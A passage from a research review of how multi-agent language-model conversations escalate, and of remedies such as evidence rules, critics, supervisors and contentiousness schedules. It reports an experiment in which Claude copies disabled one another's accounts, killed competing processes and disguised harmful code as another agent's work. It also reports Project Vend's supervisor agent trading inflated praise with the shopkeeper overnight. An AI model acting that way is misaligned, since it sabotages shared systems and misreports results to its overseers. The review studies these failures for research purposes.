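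A smaller pilot better supports the worry. The group's accuracy at identifying the crop fell from 82 to 79 per cent, which Al Juboori and colleagues attribute to the weaker Claude Sonnet 4.5 talking GPT-4.1 out of correct answers. This happened even though the models were required to name new evidence. In another pilot group, explanations became slightly less specific over the debate, partly because the models spent more of each reply addressing one another. All of these outcomes concern accuracy or the quality of explanations, and no group debated without the rule.

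### What an evidence instruction changes in a dialogue

Bo, Hu and Liu (2026) come closer to a direct test in *Influencing LLM Multi-Agent Dialogue via Policy-Parameterized Prompts* by comparing dialogues with and without a request for evidence. Three small models discussed questions about land use or education for ten rounds. One model might play a farmer, another a conservationist and the third a community representative. In every round, the program added to each model's prompt the three most relevant passages from that model's own collection of documents.

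Some dialogues had no rule about how to reply. Under a light rule, agents had to answer the question first, then give one or two pieces of evidence, all within a maximum length. Under a structured rule, agents had to sort the earlier discussion into supporting points, threats, conflicts and chances to cooperate, then reply in no more than three sentences, giving priority to citing their documents.

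| Subject and rule | Turns using evidence | Turns opposing the previous speaker | Similarity to assigned role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land, no rule | 10% | 28% | 0.48 |
| Land, light | 28% | 31% | 0.47 |
| Land, structured | 20% | 22% | 0.47 |
| Education, no rule | 16% | 15% | 0.48 |
| Education, light | 30% | 13% | 0.47 |
| Education, structured | 20% | 7% | 0.51 |

The light rule roughly doubled or tripled the use of evidence, but more than two-thirds of turns still contained none by this measure. The measure is crude: it detects key phrases from the retrieved passages, so it can miss an accurate paraphrase and count a misleading citation. Compliance also depended on the models. When Qwen3 played all three parts, the light rule raised the use of evidence only from 14 to 16 per cent. When the original three models swapped roles, it rose from 6 to 42 per cent in one arrangement and from 12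 to 24 per cent in another.

More evidence did not clearly reduce opposition. Under the light rule, rebuttals became slightly more common in the land discussions and slightly less common in the education ones. The structured rule reduced rebuttals, although the paper's text says both rules increased them. But that rule also made agents look for chances to cooperate and shortened their replies, so the reduction may have nothing to do with evidence.

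Bo and colleagues also varied the emphasis on evidence by itself. In land discussions with no other rule, telling agents to provide concrete evidence before concluding raised its use from 10 to 30 per cent, but opposition stayed at 28 per cent and agents repeated themselves more. Telling them to state their role and position first raised opposition from 28 to 45 per cent. With the light rule added, it was still 45 per cent. In terms of the gain formula, asking for evidence did little to offset the push from an assigned role.

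These results don't settle whether evidence reduces escalation. A rebuttal can be calm, and a moderate farmer can match an assigned farmer role as closely as an extreme one. The published round-by-round curves cover responsiveness, repetition and the use of evidence, but not opposition, so a change in how quickly conflict developed might not show up in them.

### Using evidence to plan a turn

A developer can bring in evidence before the agent writes its message, instead of asking for citations in the message. In *Decoupling Thought from Speech*, Masłowski and Chudziak (2026) built a system that first privately predicts the worst objection an opponent could raise, retrieves relevant passages and writes a short strategy. It then writes the public message from that strategy, without direct access to the passages.

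The test used 270 debates about simulated crises, such as a blackout. Three agents defended incompatible policies, and the program interrupted them with missing information, spreading failures, forced trade-offs or personal attacks. A third of the debates used the full system, a third used private planning without retrieved passages, and a third had no private planning.

The full system raised a model judge's average rating of argument quality from 0.694 to 0.822. Planning without retrieved passages had no significant effect. Quality dropped severely after an interruption in 4 of 90 debates with the full system, compared with 75 of 90 without planning and 72 of 90 with planning but no retrieved passages.

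Agents in the two weaker conditions could also retrieve passages while writing their public messages, so the study did not compare agents with evidence to agents without it. The improvement may have come from using the passages to plan, from keeping them out of the writing step, or from both. Masłowski and Chudziak also acknowledge that the system's strict retrieval step may have favoured debates where it found suitable passages. The judge's ratings correlated only weakly with human ratings (0.38, where 1 is perfect).

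The passages stated each agent's doctrine, for example that it must protect the core of a network or must never sacrifice some people for others. Retrieving them could help an agent argue well without giving it any reason to reconsider, and might make its position firmer.

The study did not measure escalation. Its closest test was the personal attack, after which agents with the full system engaged with one another about as much as those without planning, as the researchers had predicted. Engagement does not show whether the agents became less hostile. The benefit to argument quality also appeared early and then narrowed. For clarity, cogency and relevance, the full system's scores changed less favourably than the baseline's by 0.05 to 0.06 per turn. The researchers describe this as a stable plateau, but the advantage was mainly in higher scores overall, not in how the scores changed from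 turn to turn.

### When all the agents have the same evidence

A rule requiring evidence can bring less new information into a conversation when every agent reads the same documents. In *More Debate, Same Evidence*, Ji (2026) studied three copies of GPT-5.5 Chat that had to decide whether a set of documents supported a claim. One copy acted as a sceptic, one as an advocate and one as an expert in the subject. They answered separately, read one another's arguments, and answered again. The study covered 1,950 examples from six sets of test questions.

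Discussion could draw attention to a detail that one copy had missed, but it could not add a source that none of the copies had. The second round produced little new material. Ji measured how far each second-round argument differed in meaning from everything in the first round, and the median distance was only 0.068, where 0 means no difference. The copies also tended to make the same mistakes. In a separate test, 49 of 120 examples came out wrong under all eight versions of the prompts.

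An agent's confidence in the second round correlated at 0.69 with its confidence in the first, but at only 0.10 with whether it was right. Agents that reported confidence of at least 0.9 were right about 58 per cent of the time, slightly less often than those that reported between 0.6 and 0.7. Confidence was therefore a poor guide to the strength of an agent's evidence, even though the agent had the documents in front of it. The correlations do not show whether confidence escalated, because if every agent had raised its confidence by 0.1, the correlation between rounds would have been perfect.

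Ji also varied the conditions of the discussion, with accuracy as the outcome:

- Speaking order changed accuracy by 8 points on scientific claims and by 1.6 to 4 points on the other five sets. When the sceptic spoke first, the group leaned towards calling claims unsupported, and when the advocate did, it leaned the other way.
- Temperature changed accuracy by at most 2 points on the two sets tested, with no consistent direction. Each setting had only one run.
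- Hiding the previous round lowered accuracy from 83.6 to 78.8 per cent on a set of claims from Wikipedia.

The effect of temperature on accuracy is little guide to its effect on severity. In the wargame with Mistral, severity fell sharply at low temperatures. The result for hidden history is more useful as a warning, because hiding earlier turns to calm a debate might also make it less accurate.

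Speaking order can favour later speakers too. In *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), other agents adopted a misinformed agent's answer in 24 to 62 per cent of cases when that agent spoke last, but in no more than 17 per cent when it spoke first. Tests of an evidence rule therefore need to vary the speaking order, because its effect may otherwise be mistaken for an effect of the evidence.

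Ji also compared the group with a single agent. The group's results ranged from 8.5 points better to 4.4 points worse. The single agent was a different model, GPT-5 mini, so these figures do not isolate the effect of discussion.

Agents that must give evidence in every turn can run out of it when they share the same documents. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* told its debaters that repeating a quotation brought no advantage and that they should always introduce more. In a thirty-turn conversation about a short report, agents would soon use up the relevant lines. They would then have to repeat themselves, quote something marginal or invent a quotation, and an exact-match check would catch only the invented quotation.

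Giving agents different sources could help. In *Tool-MAD* (2026), agents use different search tools to verify claims and criticise what the others find. In a case about the Fort Myers Police Department, one search found that the chief had recently died, while the official answer relied on older information. The agents then compared how recent and reliable their sources were, which gave them something to discuss other than who was more certain. This too was a test of fact-checking and did not measure intensity.

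*TRACE* (2026) proposes that agreement between models should carry little weight without new, audited evidence, even when the models come from different companies, because their training texts overlap. The same reasoning applies to escalation, since two models can both become alarmed about a crisis without having found separate reasons for alarm.

### Evidence that makes a weak argument look stronger

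Retrieved material can also make a flawed argument more credible. In the Mill Street debate, an agent could correctly quote the fall in injuries from nine to five, then conclude that anyone who opposes the closure wants people to get hurt. The accusation does not follow from the figures, but a rule that checks only quotations would allow this turn, and the quotation might make the accusation more damaging.

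None of the experiments above made the direct test, which would be to show readers the same flawed argument with and without its citations. The nearest evidence comes from *Towards Mitigating Fabricated Consensus* (Masłowski and Chudziak, 2026), in which Gemini 3 Flash summarised debates between agents that had drawn on a shared set of documents. The prompt pushed the model towards a consensus and gave it no explicit way to report that there was none. A stronger model then checked each sentence of the summaries against the record. On average, it found support for only 29 per cent of the sentences after debates with severe conflict, and 18 per cent after milder ones.

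Having plenty of source material therefore did not keep unsupported claims out of the result. The researchers argue that more documents give a model more chances to invent connections between them, but they did not test this by varying the number of documents. In a study with 33 readers, two-thirds found the unchecked summaries more fluent and diplomatic. But when the debate had ended in deadlock, about three-quarters recognised the checked report as more faithful to the evidence.

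### Blocking unsupported text

The same study tested the blocking version, although only on the final summary. The program calculated a simple score:

score = supported sentences ÷ all sentences

If the score was below 0.95, the program flagged the unsupported sentences for the writing model and prompted it for another draft. After three failed attempts, the program published a report of the disagreement instead.

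Rewriting raised the average score to 0.62 after severe conflict and 0.59 after milder conflict. Most summaries still failed, and the program blocked 75 per cent of those written after severe conflict and 60 per cent of those written after milder conflict. For the deadlocked debate, readers trusted the report of disagreement more than the invented compromise, rating them 3.27 and 2.45 on a five-point scale.

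The choice of checker mattered a lot. When Gemini 3 Flash both wrote and checked the summaries, it wrongly approved unsupported compromises 85.6 per cent of the time. With the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro as the checker, the program rejected 63.3 per cent of the outputs from irreconcilable debates. The researchers also used the stronger model's verdicts as the standard for judging support, and they acknowledge that they still need to compare those verdicts with human ones. Even so, a developer who has each agent check its own turns to save money could easily end up with a rule that blocks very little.

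Masłowski and Chudziak plan to move this kind of check into the debate itself. The threshold would then need to change, because a score of 0.95 allows only one unsupported sentence in twenty, so a message with fewer than twenty sentences would need support for every one. No document can support a question, an apology or the sentence "I was wrong about that", so a strict check would block the turns most likely to calm a quarrel. If the program exempted questions, an agent could still attack its opponent by asking "do you care about injured children at all?"

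A gate meant to lower the gain would also have to check each turn against outside documents only. The summary gate accepts the debate transcript as evidence, which makes sense because a summary reports what the agents said. During a conversation, the same rule would let one agent's exaggeration count as evidence for the next agent's.

Experimenters would also have to report how many turns the gate blocked, since a conversation can look calmer just because fewer messages get through. The gate could also increase the number of model calls in a thirty-turn conversation from 30 to 180, if it allows up to three drafts per turn and checks each one with a model call.

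## Critics, devil's advocates and supervisors

An evidence rule can catch an unsupported claim, but it doesn't give agents a reason to disagree. Two agents that both like a plan can cite accurate figures in its favour and still make each other far too confident. One remedy is to add a critic, an agent told to challenge what the others say. A devil's advocate is a critic that opposes the prevailing view whatever its merit. Developers also use supervisors, which have authority over other agents and can set targets or refuse requests.

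### Why a critic can calm one conversation and inflame another

A critic can dampen enthusiasm but worsen hostility. Suppose two agents have spent ten turns praising a plan to open fifty shops, and a critic writes "the sales figures don't support this". That gives the next speaker the first unenthusiastic message in the transcript to respond to. The same message would add another accusation if the agents had spent those turns accusing each other of inventing the figures. In the gain formula, the critic would lower the gain for enthusiasm but add a push for hostility.

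Groups of models often agree too readily. In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) had groups of three small models answer questions, read one another's reasoning for two rounds and then vote. On common-sense questions, all ten groups voted less accurately after the debate than before it, by 0.8 to 8 percentage points. On general-knowledge questions, the accuracy of a group of one Llama and two Mistral models fell from 40 to 28 per cent. But six of the ten groups improved on school maths problems. Models frequently gave up correct answers after reading a peer's flawed reasoning, and Wynn and colleagues think the models favoured agreement over challenge. None of the groups had a critic, so the study doesn't show whether adding one would help.

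There is also some evidence that disagreement can raise confidence. In *Synthetic Socratic Debates* (2025), agents with different personas debated moral decisions. Each agent gave its chosen answer a higher probability at the end of the debate than at the start, whether or not it had changed its answer. Appeals to emotion became weaker over the same debates.

Criticism sometimes changes a confident agent's answer. Vamosi counted 577 cases in which the first speaker gave a wrong answer with more than 90 per cent confidence and the debate then corrected it. However, the models were more likely to accept confident arguments, either because those arguments were better or because the models responded to the stated confidence. If the second explanation is right, a critic has to sound confident to have any effect, which adds more confidence to the transcript.

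Opposition can also escalate into action. In one experiment from Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), three copies of a Claude model had instructions to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language. At first, none knew about the others. The copies quickly assumed that someone was obstructing them on purpose. They disabled one another's accounts, wrote scripts that repeatedly shut down competing processes, and disguised harmful code as another agent's work.

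Some of these conflicts ended in a truce after the agents recognised that their instructions conflicted and that their colleagues weren't hostile. Claude Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98 per cent of its runs, while most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. None of these agents was a critic, but the result suggests that a critic may provoke less hostility if the other agents know that objecting is its assigned job.

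### The fixed critic

The simplest design gives one agent the critic's role for the whole conversation. A clear example is the "devil" in *RedDebate* (2025), a system that uses debate to make models' answers safer. Its prompt requires the devil to reject the other agents' responses whether or not they are accurate, and to point out even minor or speculative flaws. The devil must keep opposing the others even if they improve their answers.

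An agent gains nothing by conceding a point to this devil's advocate, which opposes concessions as much as insults. In the gain formula, its opposition is a constant push. This might stop two agents from increasing each other's enthusiasm for an idea, but it could also prolong a quarrel after the other side has conceded.

A critic that always objects conveys little information. Suppose a sincere dissenter objects to 80 per cent of bad plans and 20 per cent of good ones. If a plan has an even chance of being bad, the dissenter's objection raises that chance to 80 per cent. An objection from a critic that opposes every plan leaves the chance at 50 per cent, so the others can learn only from its content.

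#### A critic that can hold back

Wang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Silence is Not Consensus*, designed a more selective critic for panels of agents that answer medical questions. They called it the Catfish Agent, after the idea that a catfish keeps a tank of sardines moving and alive. It was meant to prevent "silent agreement", in which the panel settles on a diagnosis without discussing it. In two earlier medical systems, this happened in 61 to 89 per cent of hard questions.

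A coordinating agent first sorts each question by difficulty, and the critic's role grows with it:

- On an easy question, the critic reviews the coordinator's own diagnosis.
- On an intermediate question, it joins a panel of specialists and has a specialty of its own.
- On the hardest questions, several teams work in sequence, and the critic moves between them and chooses whichever medical role suits its objection.

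The critic also adjusts its tone. It asks a gentle question if the agents are converging on thin evidence, presses harder if their conclusion lacks support, and challenges them outright if they have all agreed quickly and uncritically. On intermediate questions, the discussion ends if two consecutive objections fail to reopen it.

In one case, a team was leaning towards a type of drug that protects the kidneys for a woman with diabetes and kidney disease. The critic, speaking as a kidney specialist, pointed out that this would not treat her high blood pressure and asked how the team would lower it safely. The team switched to a blood-pressure drug. Later in the same case, the critic decided not to intervene.

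The researchers removed parts of the design to see which mattered, and tested the system on hard medical exam questions, using GPT-4o for every agent. They measured silence only on intermediate questions.

| Critic | Accuracy | Intermediate questions with silent agreement |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | 21 of 34 |
| Advises the coordinator only | 39% | 17 of 33 |
| Joins the panel only | 44% | 10 of 30 |
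| Does both, without adjusting its tone | 45% | 10 of 43 |
| Does both and adjusts its tone | 50% | 6 of 35 |

The rise in accuracy is better evidence that the critic was useful than the drop in silence, because a panel is less likely to be silent when one member's job is to speak up. The benefit of adjusting the tone is less certain, because it amounts to about five questions in a hundred. The coordinator also sorted the questions differently each time, so the rates of silence come from different sets of questions. Without a placebo, the experiment can't separate the value of the objections from the value of more discussion.

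The critic didn't help everywhere. On another set of medical questions, the full system scored 28.8 per cent with GPT-4o, while the best competing method scored 38.4. Wang and colleagues think that many of those questions were too simple to benefit from a panel.

The study supports using a critic to counter early agreement, but it did not measure hostility or changes in confidence, so it provides no direct evidence about runaway escalation. Adjusting the critic's tone as the study does is still a sensible way to avoid inflaming a quarrel. The critic pushes back harder the more the group agrees, whereas the contrarian moderators in the opinion network always took the opposite side at full strength. In a hostile debate there would be little agreement to disrupt, so this kind of critic should mostly hold back.

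#### Forced disagreement

Qian tested the effect of a compelled objection more directly, in debates between pairs of different models. At a chosen turn, Qian privately instructed one model (the challenger) to oppose the main conclusion of the message it was answering. The other model (the recipient) replied without any extra instruction, and the debate stopped there. Qian compared 300 of these cases with how the same debates had originally continued.

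| Measure | Original debate | Forced disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Challenger reports strong agreement | 52.3% | 0% |
| Recipient reports strong agreement | 50.0% | 6.3% |
| Recipient leans towards disagreement | 25.7% | 76.0% |
| Recipient changes its chosen option | 6.4% | 7.7% |
| Qwen's support for its earlier position | 6.26 | 5.54 |
| Inkling's support for its earlier position | 6.89 | 6.79 |

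The last two rows show how the recipient rated its own earlier paragraph, out of 7, after reading the challenger's argument. After neutral filler, Qwen's rating was 6.76 and Inkling's was 6.99. Compared with these baselines, the forced objection lowered Qwen's rating by 1.2 points, more than twice as much as the ordinary argument did, but barely affected Inkling's. The probability of Qwen's existing option fell by 2.5 percentage points, whereas it had risen by 4.8 in the original debates.

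The forced objections hardly changed the recipients' answers. The difference between 6.4 and 7.7 per cent is about four recipients in 300. The objections did change how the recipients replied, with three-quarters of them disagreeing in return. This shows how a critic can make a mostly agreeable conversation adversarial within two messages. It doesn't prove that hostility spread, because a recipient that still holds its view should disagree with someone who attacks it. Each debate ended after the recipient's reply, so we don't know whether the disagreement would have grown or faded.

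#### Mixing agreeable and combative agents

A developer can make some of the existing participants less agreeable instead of adding a critic. Yao and colleagues recommend mixing "peacemakers" with "troublemakers", but their results support this only modestly. They tried 45 combinations of instructions for two copies of Qwen3-32B on common-sense questions. Accuracy ranged from 81.98 to 83.87 per cent, compared with 83.62 per cent with no instruction about agreeableness.

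The best combination therefore got about three more questions right out of 1,221, which could easily happen by chance with 45 attempts to choose from. A single copy working alone did better than any of them, at 85.50 per cent. The choice of instructions mattered more when Qwen debated Llama, with accuracy ranging from 78.95 to 82.06 per cent. But that pair did best when both were troublemakers, which doesn't fit the advice to mix the two.

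The study offers stronger evidence against having only agreeable agents. Across the groups, agents that abandoned correct answers more often also scored higher for sycophancy, with a correlation of 0.90. Part of this correlation comes from how sycophancy was measured, because the model that assigned the scores checked whether agents changed their answers to match others. But groups of only peacemakers also did poorly, which supports the same conclusion.

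A troublemaker disagrees when it has grounds to, so it is closer to a sincere dissenter than to a devil's advocate. All these results concern accuracy, so they don't show whether a troublemaker makes its partner more hostile over a long conversation.

### Assigned and sincere dissent in human groups

Research on human groups suggests that assigned objections are a weak substitute for sincere ones. *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (Han and Martelaro, 2026) reviews this work and reports that people assigned to be devil's advocates can struggle to argue points they don't believe, and that their arguments come out superficial or unpersuasive. Colleagues may also come to dislike or isolate someone who constantly opposes them. *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes similar drawbacks but also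 credits the method with improving decisions by challenging the majority.

Only some of this applies to models. A model can argue fluently for almost any position, and it doesn't risk losing friends by disagreeing. But its objections may still be superficial if it has no reason of its own to object, and other agents can learn from the transcript that it opposes everything.

The nearest equivalent to sincere dissent between models is probably an agent that knows something the others don't. Anthropic tested groups of four agents on decisions such as whom to hire. All the agents received facts that favoured the wrong option, while the facts that favoured the right one were split among them. Groups of Claude Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85 per cent of the time. Groups of the other models did so between 17 and 36 per cent of the time, although a single agent with all the facts was nearly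 always right. A good reason to disagree is therefore not enough if the agent that has it doesn't share it or the others don't take it seriously.

Qian draws a related conclusion from the forced-disagreement experiment: developers should give agents different information or tools instead of ordering them to disagree. Terra, for example, changed its answer about homosexuality because Inkling raised a point missing from Terra's reasoning. Qian did not test the recommendation.

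Models have also acted as devil's advocates for people. Lee and colleagues studied 12 groups, each with three senior members and one junior member whose pay supposedly depended partly on the seniors. A model posted a counterargument after roughly every eight messages, and a separate check stopped it from repeating itself. On a seven-point scale, satisfaction rose from 5.10 to 5.55 for the decision process and from 5.31 to 5.89 for the outcome. The members did not feel significantly safer about speaking up. The check for repetition would be worth copying in conversations between models, because some simulated forum users reacted badly to a moderator that kept giving the same warning.

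Some of these benefits may not require an actual opponent. Han and Martelaro asked 45 design students to improve a website for reporting problems such as potholes. After a first draft, some students reviewed their work unaided, some followed written steps for considering conflicts between the people affected, and some received deliberately combative objections from a model. Both aided groups reported more reconsideration and made more improvements than the unaided group. The model led students to generate and discard more ideas than the written steps did.

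The written steps came from the model's own prompt, so they resemble a reflection instruction. In a conversation between agents, such private reflection might provide some of the critic's benefit without adding hostile messages to the transcript. But this study and the one by Lee and colleagues tested how people respond to a model, and models may respond differently.

### The rotating critic

A rotating critic is a role that the agents take in turn. With three agents, the controlling program gives the critic's instruction to the first agent in round one, the second in round two and the third in round three, then starts again.

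There are two main arguments for rotating the critic role. First, no agent becomes the permanent opponent, so the others have less reason to treat one participant as an obstacle. Second, each agent has to argue against its own side. This second argument is essential in a debate between two opponents, because they already attack each other's side, and rotating a critic who did only that would change nothing.

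The gain formula alone gives no reason to expect less hostility, because one critical message still enters the conversation every round and has the same effect whichever agent sends it. Any benefit has to come from something the formula leaves out, such as a feud between two particular agents or a change in the critic's own position.

An agent that argues against itself might well change its position, because its own objections stay in the transcript and it reads them before its next turn. In Qian's debates, stating an answer made a model much more likely to give it again. But the same mechanism could make an agent adopt whichever side it argued last, even if that side was weaker. Opponents could also use the assigned objections against it, with replies such as "you admitted this yourself two turns ago".

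No published experiment appears to have compared a rotating critic with a fixed one, and none measures its effect on escalation. The indirect evidence varies in how much it helps:

- The instruction to consider why the opponent might win is the best support, because it slowed the rise in confidence in the debates that Prasad and Nguyen ran. The debaters never had to argue the opposing case in public, however, so this supports the idea of questioning one's own side more than it supports rotation.
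- Systems that assign stances provide weak support. *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (2026), a survey of the field, describes one called CFMAD, in which agents argue from assigned counterfactual stances and a judge then evaluates the debate. It shows that models can take positions on request, but not that doing so calms them.
- Changing roles between questions provides almost no support. In *Dynamic Role Assignment for Multi-Agent Debate* (2026), the models hold a preliminary debate to decide which of them should fill each role for a particular question. The purpose is to match each role to the model best suited to it. A rotating critic does nearly the reverse, since every agent has to take the role, including those that are bad at it.

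Qian's experiment measured how a forced objection affected the recipient. The case for rotation depends at least as much on how making the objection affects the agent that makes it, so the experiment doesn't fill the gap.

Rotating the critic role is a plausible idea, but there is no direct evidence for it yet. Researchers could test it directly by running the same debates with no critic, a fixed critic and a rotating one, and scoring hostility and confidence at every turn. They would have to keep the speaking order the same, since that can affect the result by itself.

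### The supervisor

Unlike a critic, a supervisor can refuse as well as object. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes in unusual detail a supervisor that joined in the escalation. Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs set up a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, with a Claude model called Claudius as shopkeeper. Claudius lost money in the first phase, partly because employees persuaded it to sell tungsten cubes far too cheaply.

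In the second phase, Claudius got a chief executive, an agent named Seymour Cash. Cash set targets, such as selling 100 items in a week, and Claudius had to report back in a chat channel for the two agents. Anthropic hoped Cash would put more pressure on Claudius to perform and stop it from giving customers discounts and free products.

Cash was only partly successful. Discounts fell by about 80 per cent, and the number of free items fell by half. But Cash approved about eight times as many requests for lenient treatment of customers as the hundred or more it refused. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and both cost the shop the full price of the sale. Anthropic concluded that the shop may have started making money despite Cash, its chief executive.

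The supervisor also failed to keep the conversation calm. Staff sometimes arrived in the morning to find that the two agents had chatted all night and moved on to "eternal transcendence". In one exchange, Cash announced in capital letters that, by its own tally, the business had gone from nothing to $527 and an "infinite pipeline" in almost thirteen hours. Claudius praised this as the ultimate recognition, repeated Cash's phrases and added more. Each agent called its message final but gave the other something new to celebrate.

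Cash's role may have made matters worse, because a supervisor that is supposed to motivate its subordinate can easily add enthusiasm to every exchange. Even an ordinary message from Cash about sales targets began by congratulating Claudius and ended by telling it to build an empire.

Anthropic blamed shared blind spots, since Cash and Claudius ran on the same underlying model. In a separate incident that supports this explanation, an employee proposed a contract to buy onions at a fixed price in the future. Cash reviewed the proposal and praised it, and both agents were ready to go ahead until another employee told them that a US law from 1958 bans such contracts.

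Suppose a worker makes a mistake in 10 per cent of decisions. A supervisor that independently misses one mistake in ten would reduce the rate of uncorrected mistakes to 1 per cent, while one that misses every mistake the worker makes would leave it at 10 per cent. Copies of a model fall somewhere between these extremes, but they can be very alike. In one of Anthropic's later experiments, 18 of 30 agents building a game independently gave a branch of their code the same name.

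The all-night chats probably had other causes besides shared blind spots. Adding Cash gave Claudius a partner running on the same model and a channel that stayed open overnight, when there was little else to respond to. The bliss conversations in Anthropic's earlier tests arose in much the same way. A supervisor that exchanged two messages a day with Claudius would have had the same blind spots but far less opportunity to escalate.

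Firmer prompting eventually stopped Cash from rambling about spiritual matters. Anthropic does not give the prompt's wording, so it isn't clear whether the prompt banned the subject, limited the conversation or told Cash to focus on business.

Mandatory checks helped in a different way, by bringing in outside facts that another copy of the model could not supply from its own judgement. Claudius had to verify prices and delivery times with its product research tools before quoting them. Prices rose and waits became longer, but its promises to customers were more realistic, and Anthropic counts this among its most effective changes. However, there is no evidence that the checks shortened the nightly conversations.

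A third agent, Clothius, designed and sold merchandise. Anthropic considered it a more successful addition than Cash and thought this was partly because its work was clearly separate from Claudius's. Two agents with different jobs have less reason to exchange congratulations overnight, although Anthropic did not report how much Clothius and Claudius talked.

Project Vend was a field trial without a control group. During the second phase, Anthropic also introduced newer models, a better inventory system, wider web access and new instructions. Employees grew tired of pressing Claudius for discounts around the same time. The trial is good evidence that a supervisor can become part of the escalation, but weak evidence for how much any single remedy helped.

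A more systematic comparison also found little benefit from giving one agent authority. In its 2026 experiments, Anthropic had groups of agents spend 12 hours building a fantasy game. Some groups were only told to form teams, some were assigned roles, and some had a chief executive whose assignments the others had to accept. The games were bad under all three setups, and the prompts made little difference. The experiment tested how well the agents coordinated, so it doesn't show whether a chief executive made conversations more or less intense.

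A supervisor with a narrower job may do better. When Yao and colleagues added a third Qwen model to judge debates between two Qwen copies, accuracy on common-sense questions rose from 83.62 to 86.65 per cent. In separate tests, varying the judge's agreeableness made little difference. The judge was useful even though it ran on the same model as the debaters and shared their blind spots. It chose between their answers without joining the debate, so it could not exchange praise with them. But part of the improvement may have come from breaking ties, because two debaters who still disagree cannot form a majority.

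## Deciding when to intervene and when to stop

The two shop agents in Project Vend could congratulate each other all night partly because no rule ended the chat. Most of the restraints described so far also lack rules for when to intervene or stop. A moderator that cannot stay silent interrupts calm discussions, and a devil's advocate keeps objecting after the others have conceded.

Developers can also choose when to intervene. They can use a schedule set in advance, such as every eighth turn, or a trigger that fires when a score crosses a threshold. They can use a stopping rule to end the conversation.

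### Lowering contentiousness round by round

*SocraSynth* (Chang, 2024) put two models on opposite sides of a question and gave them a contentiousness setting, which determines how hard they should attack each other's arguments. The setting starts at 0.9, and the program divides it by 1.2 after each round, so it falls to 0.75, then 0.63. Rebuttals end once the setting reaches 0.1 or the arguments stop improving, and both sides then make closing statements. If the arguments kept improving, the schedule would allow 12 rounds of rebuttal.

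The setting changed GPT-4's tone in a debate on gene editing. At 0.9, the model used phrases such as "unacceptable risks". At 0.5, it weighed benefits against risks, and at 0.0, it called the technology a "groundbreaking advance". A schedule that lowers the setting to 0.0 could therefore replace a quarrel with mutual praise, so a developer who wants calm should aim for the middle of the scale.

*EVINCE* (Chang, 2024) added measurements to the schedule. Each model gives probabilities for several possible answers, and the program calculates how far apart the two sets of probabilities are and how much information they share. A judge also scores the arguments. According to the text, the debate ends when these measures level off, but the printed algorithm ends it only when one of them gets worse. That algorithm could let two models repeat themselves indefinitely, but would stop a debate as soon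 as they moved further apart.

On 304 medical cases, pairing models this way raised diagnostic accuracy by 4 to 5 percentage points over single models. That comparison doesn't separate the effect of timing from the effect of having a second model.

### How MACI works

The most developed system of this kind is MACI. *Multi-Agent Collaborative Intelligence* (Chang and Chang, 2025) describes it as having two dials, one for the standard of evidence and one for contentiousness. Debates should begin with wide disagreement, so that the models explore many answers, and then move towards a conclusion.

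A moderating program sets contentiousness at 0.7, 0.8 or 0.9, starting higher when the evidence is poor and the models disagree. Each round then has five steps:

1. Both models give probabilities for the possible answers, along with arguments and the passages that support them.
2. The program scores each argument twice. One score measures how relevant its evidence is, and the other is a quality rating from judges outside the debaters' model families. An argument enters the shared record only if it passes both thresholds, which start at 0.5 for evidence and 0.3 for quality.
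3. The program combines the two models' probabilities, giving more weight to the model with the better arguments. It then calculates how much uncertainty the round removed and how far the two models still disagree.
4. It checks whether either kind of progress has levelled off. For disagreement, it divides the average recent fall by the average recent level, and a small result counts as a plateau.
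5. It adjusts both dials and decides whether to stop.

The rule for contentiousness is:

next contentiousness = current contentiousness − 0.2 × *I* − 0.2 × *D*

*I* is 1 if the fall in uncertainty has levelled off and 0 otherwise, and *D* is defined the same way for disagreement. If both have levelled off, a setting of 0.9 drops to 0.5. The setting cannot go below 0. When *I* is 1, the program also raises both thresholds for admitting arguments, up to a maximum.

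The debate stops when *I* and *D* have both been 1 for two rounds in a row, the evidence meets the current standard, and at least 30 per cent (by default) of all the passages cited appear on both sides. The last condition is meant to catch models that agree for unrelated reasons. The debate also stops if the program runs out of budget or the arguments stay poor.

In the main text's version of the rule, a rise in disagreement counts as zero progress, so models that keep moving apart trigger the same reduction in contentiousness as models that have stalled. That is useful, but the program could also stop the debate as though it had settled. In the appendix's version, *D* is 1 only if disagreement has changed by less than 0.05 in either direction, so rapidly growing disagreement would not lower contentiousness through *D* at all. Anyone using MACI to restrain escalation would need to choose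 between the two versions.

The two published case studies don't clearly follow either version. In a debate about dengue fever, disagreement fell from 0.56 to 0.37 and then to 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. Contentiousness dropped by 0.2 each round, and the debate stopped right after the largest fall in disagreement. In the hepatitis case, contentiousness also dropped by 0.2 each round while disagreement was still falling. Both patterns look more like a fixed schedule than a response to plateaus in disagreement.

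### What the guarantees assume

Chang and Chang offer mathematical guarantees that disagreement will not rise and that the debate will end. The first guarantee assumes that every model moves part of the way towards the group's average in each round:

next view = (1 − *b*) × own view + *b* × average view + noise

If *b* is 0.25 and there is no noise, disagreement shrinks by at least a quarter per round. But the formula excludes models that become more extreme when challenged and so move away from the average. Whether models do this is most of what a researcher studying escalation would want to find out.

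The proof also handles noise by assuming that the program rejects any update that increases disagreement. The published algorithm instead filters arguments by their quality, so a model could pass the filter by citing excellent evidence while moving further from its opponent.

The second guarantee assumes that the measures have limits and that progress doesn't reverse. If the debate continues only while every few rounds bring at least a minimum improvement, it must eventually stop because the measures can't improve forever. But if disagreement swung between 0.2 and 0.6, the main text's test would count each fall as progress and not count the rises against it, so it would never detect a plateau. A fixed limit of ten rounds guarantees an end without any of these assumptions.

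### What MACI's controls improved

The measured results are more persuasive than the guarantees. Chang and Chang tested MACI with GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all 2024 models, and removed some of its controls to see what changed. One test used 1,500 medical cases. In the other, two models with opposing partisan outlooks rated the political slant of 619 news articles from −2 to 2, and the score was the average distance from 0.

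| Version | Correct first diagnosis | Distance from neutral in news ratings |
|---|---|---|
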